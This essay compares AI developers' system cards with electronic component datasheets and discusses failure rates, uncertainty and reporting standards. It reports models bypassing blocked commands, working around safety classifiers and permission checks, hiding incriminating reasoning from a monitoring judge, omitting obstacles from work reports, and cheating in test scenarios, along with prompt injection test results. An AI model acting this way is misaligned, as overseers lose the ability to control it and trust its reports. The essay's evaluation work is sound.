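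A second pair of results shows how narrowly a failure rate can apply. OpenAI tested whether its models respect restrictions. When another model had blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. When the obstacle was an error message or a content policy, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A datasheet with a single rate for "respects restrictions" would not show how much the rate depends on the obstacle.

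### Sample sizes, intervals and units

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but not in its tables of harmful office outcomes and health scores. The missing intervals matter most where the rates are close to zero. In the office test, GPT-6 Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without the confirmation policy and 0.3% with it. If 0.3% is a single failure, there were about 290 to 400 tests, and the two results are practically the same. A result of 0.0% from that many tests has a 95% upper bound of 0.7% to 1%. Readers could calculate this bound if the number of tests appeared next to the result.

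OpenAI updated the card on 9 September to add that a test without failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. But the card doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate, which would help readers judge how strong the evidence is.

Some figures also need converting before anyone can compare them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra failed to resist 0.21% of indirect attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to resist 3.77%, an 18-fold improvement. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the figures were 8.5% and 27.0%, a threefold improvement. These are the chances that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, still nearly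 three times OpenAI's figure. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences between the attacks used in the two tests.

OpenAI uses a stricter measure for attackers who adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The model succeeds only if it withstands all n attempts, which is pass^k applied to security.

### Judges that read the model's reasoning

OpenAI's closest equivalent to an operational profile is a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. On the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regards this as evidence about internal use more than about customer use, because customers' tasks differ.

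The judge in this simulation flagged misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But OpenAI reports in the same card that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there, so some of the fall in flags could come from the judge missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. If the judge caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's, for example, the true reduction would be about 30%, not 53%. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to measure the judge's catch rate separately for each model.

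Anthropic publishes an incident rate from real use, which is rarer. It monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with their permission checks disabled. A completion is a single response, and an agent can need hundreds of them for one task. If incidents were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean an incident in about 2% of tasks with 200 completions. The figure also covers only what the monitoring caught, and Anthropic found some weak evidence that this model may be harder to monitor than earlier ones.

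### Which model the figures describe

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic tests one or the other depending on the purpose, and states in each section which one it used. Fable's safeguards sometimes block harmless requests, so a success rate measured on Mythos could overstate how often Fable works for a biologist.

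The instructions a model receives along with a request also affect the results. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it handled these requests better with the safety instructions Anthropic uses on its own website. A company that used the model without those instructions should expect more failures than one that added them.

Anthropic also reports that the new model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. Reporting these results together is good practice for a datasheet because it shows readers what changed and whether the overall difference could be chance. Comparisons with other companies' models are less reliable because Anthropic takes most of those figures from the developers or public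 leaderboards, whose test conditions may differ.

### How long a card stays current

Comparisons over time are also difficult. In an addendum to its GPT-5 card, OpenAI measured hallucination with SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The GPT-6 Astra card uses conversations that users had flagged, so the two results can't show whether the hallucination rate rose or fell between the models. Developers often have good reason to change a test, since one that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them. But OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, and even the new card's figures for older models may describe later versions of those models.

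The cards change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores, which it had measured with the wrong configuration. The same day, it announced new versions of some alignment tests and added an appendix with Astra's results on them.

New models come out before corrections to earlier documents are settled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October, its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Counting the document before these, OpenAI published four in 75 days. Anthropic's card and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) were 69 days apart. Both periods are shorter than the 90 days' notice that some chip makers give before they change a part.

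The cards in this series share many headings, which helps a reader follow one test from model to model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often failed to mention obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores may still mean lost ground, because later models face harder challenges and are better at recognising tests. The same score may therefore not mean the same thing from one language model to the next, whereas a component test result means the same thing every year if the conditions are the same.

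| | Component standards | GPT-6 Astra card | Claude 5.1 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | Failure modes for each type of part | A separate definition for each test | Separate tests for harmful answers, false claims of finished work and other failures |
| Test conditions | Shared reference conditions | Mostly without product safeguards | The configuration tested, named in each section |
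| Uncertainty | A stated confidence level | 95% intervals for fixed jailbreak prompts, none for office tasks or health | Error bars for factual accuracy |
| Results by domain | A rate for each type of part | By type of harm, and for health | By field, including coding, health care and languages |
| Change of conditions | Conversion factors | Office tasks with and without a confirmation policy | Harmful requests with and without website instructions |
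| Wording | Not applicable | Prompts written by attackers | Prompts written by attackers |
| Earlier versions | Comparable at reference conditions | Compared in the same card, but older cards mostly not comparable | Compared with earlier Claude models |
| Validity | The part's useful life | A dated list of changes | The final version of two named models |

Attack tests are only a partial substitute for tests of ordinary rewordings and typos.

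### Rules that require numbers and rules that require descriptions

Several bodies have tried to standardise such reports. In January 2026 NIST published a draft of its voluntary guidance AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results. It recommends that evaluators quantify the uncertainty of their results and make no broader claim than the test supports. Evaluators decide for themselves what failure rate is acceptable and how many tests are enough.

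Pan and colleagues describe another NIST draft, the TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage method in which evaluators set objectives, build tests suited to the context, take measurements and then question the evidence. Pan and colleagues themselves consider a reliability claim meaningful only if it combines a definition of failure, a specified range of use and documented evidence from the exact configuration in service.

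McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a narrower and more demanding standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts and provide a three-page template. A report should give the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs, and describe how graders marked the answers and how the testers got the best performance out of the model. Most of these details would be just as useful in a report on a test of legal advice.

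Princeton University researchers told NIST in their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that the field has no agreed way to measure an agent's reliability beyond its accuracy. They want NIST to standardise tests with repeated runs, reworded requests and stated confidence, and to help keep benchmarks free of errors. They also propose separate guidance for each kind of use, much as safety integrity levels tie the required failure probability to the consequences of a failure. For example, a customer-service agent that handles money would need higher scores than a research assistant used inside a company.

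Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to declare its level of accuracy, and the metric used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the known circumstances that could affect accuracy, the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs. Together, these give an accuracy figure, the conditions that could affect it and a period of validity, which is much of what a datasheet would contain.

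The duty applies to systems for particular sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, not to a general language model on its own. That makes the duty easier to meet, because the supplier of a screening tool knows roughly what requests the tool will receive. The articles don't require a confidence interval. A supplier whose tool got 47 of 50 test applications right could declare an accuracy of 94%, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%.

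These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have so far been more cautious about numbers. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on AI in functions that keep people safe, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class, and the second with additional measures, but no known measures are sufficient for the third. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a model against it. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, not how often its models fail.

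| Document | Force | Numbers required |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Law, for high-risk systems | Accuracy level, but no interval |
| STREAM | Voluntary | Scores, uncertainty and number of runs |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Results with their uncertainty |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | No failure rates |

None of these documents sets a maximum failure rate for language models or supplies reference conditions, so two companies could comply with them and still publish figures that buyers cannot compare.

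Research papers that introduce benchmarks often leave out statistical uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks and found that most didn't report whether differences were statistically significant. A developer that copies the method from such a paper will probably leave out uncertainty estimates too.

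### Failure rates from an outside tester

An outside tester can avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same test. Gray Swan does this with its attack benchmark, though it isn't completely independent, since it worked with OpenAI on tests for the GPT-6 Astra card. Suppose another laboratory ran four models as agents in 25 scenarios that gave them a chance to cheat, and reported that model A cheated in 1% of runs, model B in 4%, model C in 8% and model D in 60%. These figures would look like failure rates from a component catalogue, with the same definition of failure and the same test conditions for every model.

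The difference between 1% and 60% would be far too large to be chance. The gap between model B's 4% and model C's 8% could easily be chance with five runs of each scenario, but would be hard to explain by chance with 40, provided the runs were independent.

An average over scenarios can also hide a weak spot. If all of model A's cheating occurred in one scenario, it cheated in 25% of the runs there and never in the other 24 scenarios. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would see much more cheating than the average. And 25 scenarios are a small sample of the situations an agent could face. Even if a model didn't cheat in any of them, it could still cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios (95% upper bound).

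A buyer would also need to know how often its own tasks give an agent the chance to cheat. If one task in 100 does, and the laboratory's rates hold for those tasks, model D would cheat on 0.6% of all tasks and model A on 0.01%. Ordinary mistakes, which the cheating rates don't cover, would matter more for most tasks. To use the rates as a specification, the buyer would need uncertainty intervals, results for each scenario, and a rule for when a new model version makes the rates out of date. The rates would be useful for comparing models even without this information.

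### Objections to publishing failure rates

One objection to publishing a figure is that developers will improve the figure instead of the model. The health scores in the GPT-6 Astra card show how this could happen. Longer answers tend to score higher on the HealthBench test because they have more chances to include something the graders reward. Without a correction, a developer could raise its score by making its model's answers longer. OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers at the same rate. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before this adjustment and trailed it by 56.5 to 57.0 afterward.

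Testers can make this harder by keeping the test away from the people who train the model. OpenAI wrote some of its tests after GPT-6 Astra's training had finished, and half of its fixed jailbreak prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training. Outsiders can't check the questions in a secret test, but an independent laboratory could hold them and replace them regularly. Developers already compete on benchmark scores, so withholding failure rates would only leave them with less useful targets.

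False assurance is a more serious worry, and there is evidence of it in electronics. Peter and colleagues consider continued use of the military handbook misleading to customers and designers. Its compilers last revised it in 1995, when typical chip features were about 500 nanometres across. By the time of the critique, they were 22 nanometres. Meanwhile, the car and telephone industries had built their own prediction methods on the same assumptions. An official-looking number is easy to copy into a contract, and few of the people who rely on it will read the conditions. A failure rate for a language model could be out of date within months.

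This is a good reason not to publish a single overall failure rate, but a weaker argument against publishing rates with stated conditions. Buyers without those rates will form expectations anyway, from benchmark scores or their own impressions of a few trials. The Princeton researchers add that the implications of a failure rate depend on how people use the model. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant if someone checks its work but unacceptable otherwise. A datasheet could explain this and leave blanks where no one has tested. The handbook caused much of its damage by always giving a number, even for parts it had no data on.

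The amount of work depends on how detailed the datasheet is. For a table with 20 domains and 200 questions in each, experts who need five minutes per answer would spend about 330 hours on each version of a model. A company that writes a 200-page system card every few months can manage that. Covering 23 languages would take about 7,700 hours, or more than four years for one person, and the next version would be out long before then. Small developers would struggle even with the basic table, which is one argument for shared laboratories.

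Developers may also be reluctant to reveal so much. In the 1980s, the handbook's compilers needed better formulas for complex chips, but they couldn't use the new ones because these required figures that manufacturers treated as business secrets, such as the density of defects in their chips. A failure rate reveals much less. Chip makers publish failure rates without disclosing how many chips they scrap, and anyone with access to a language model can measure its failure rate without the developer's help.

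Rates from real use are more sensitive, because they can reveal how many customers a company has and what those customers do. Pan and colleagues want registries that record how much each system is used, in task-hours or tool calls, so that incident reports can be turned into rates. Developers could report to a registry in confidence, and it could publish the rates without the underlying totals.

Lawsuits may be a stronger deterrent to publishing error rates. The Princeton researchers cite the Air Canada case, in which a chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares, as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents tell people. A company that had published a 2% error rate could hardly claim that it didn't know its chatbot made mistakes. But its customers would have known too, and could have checked the answers that mattered to them.
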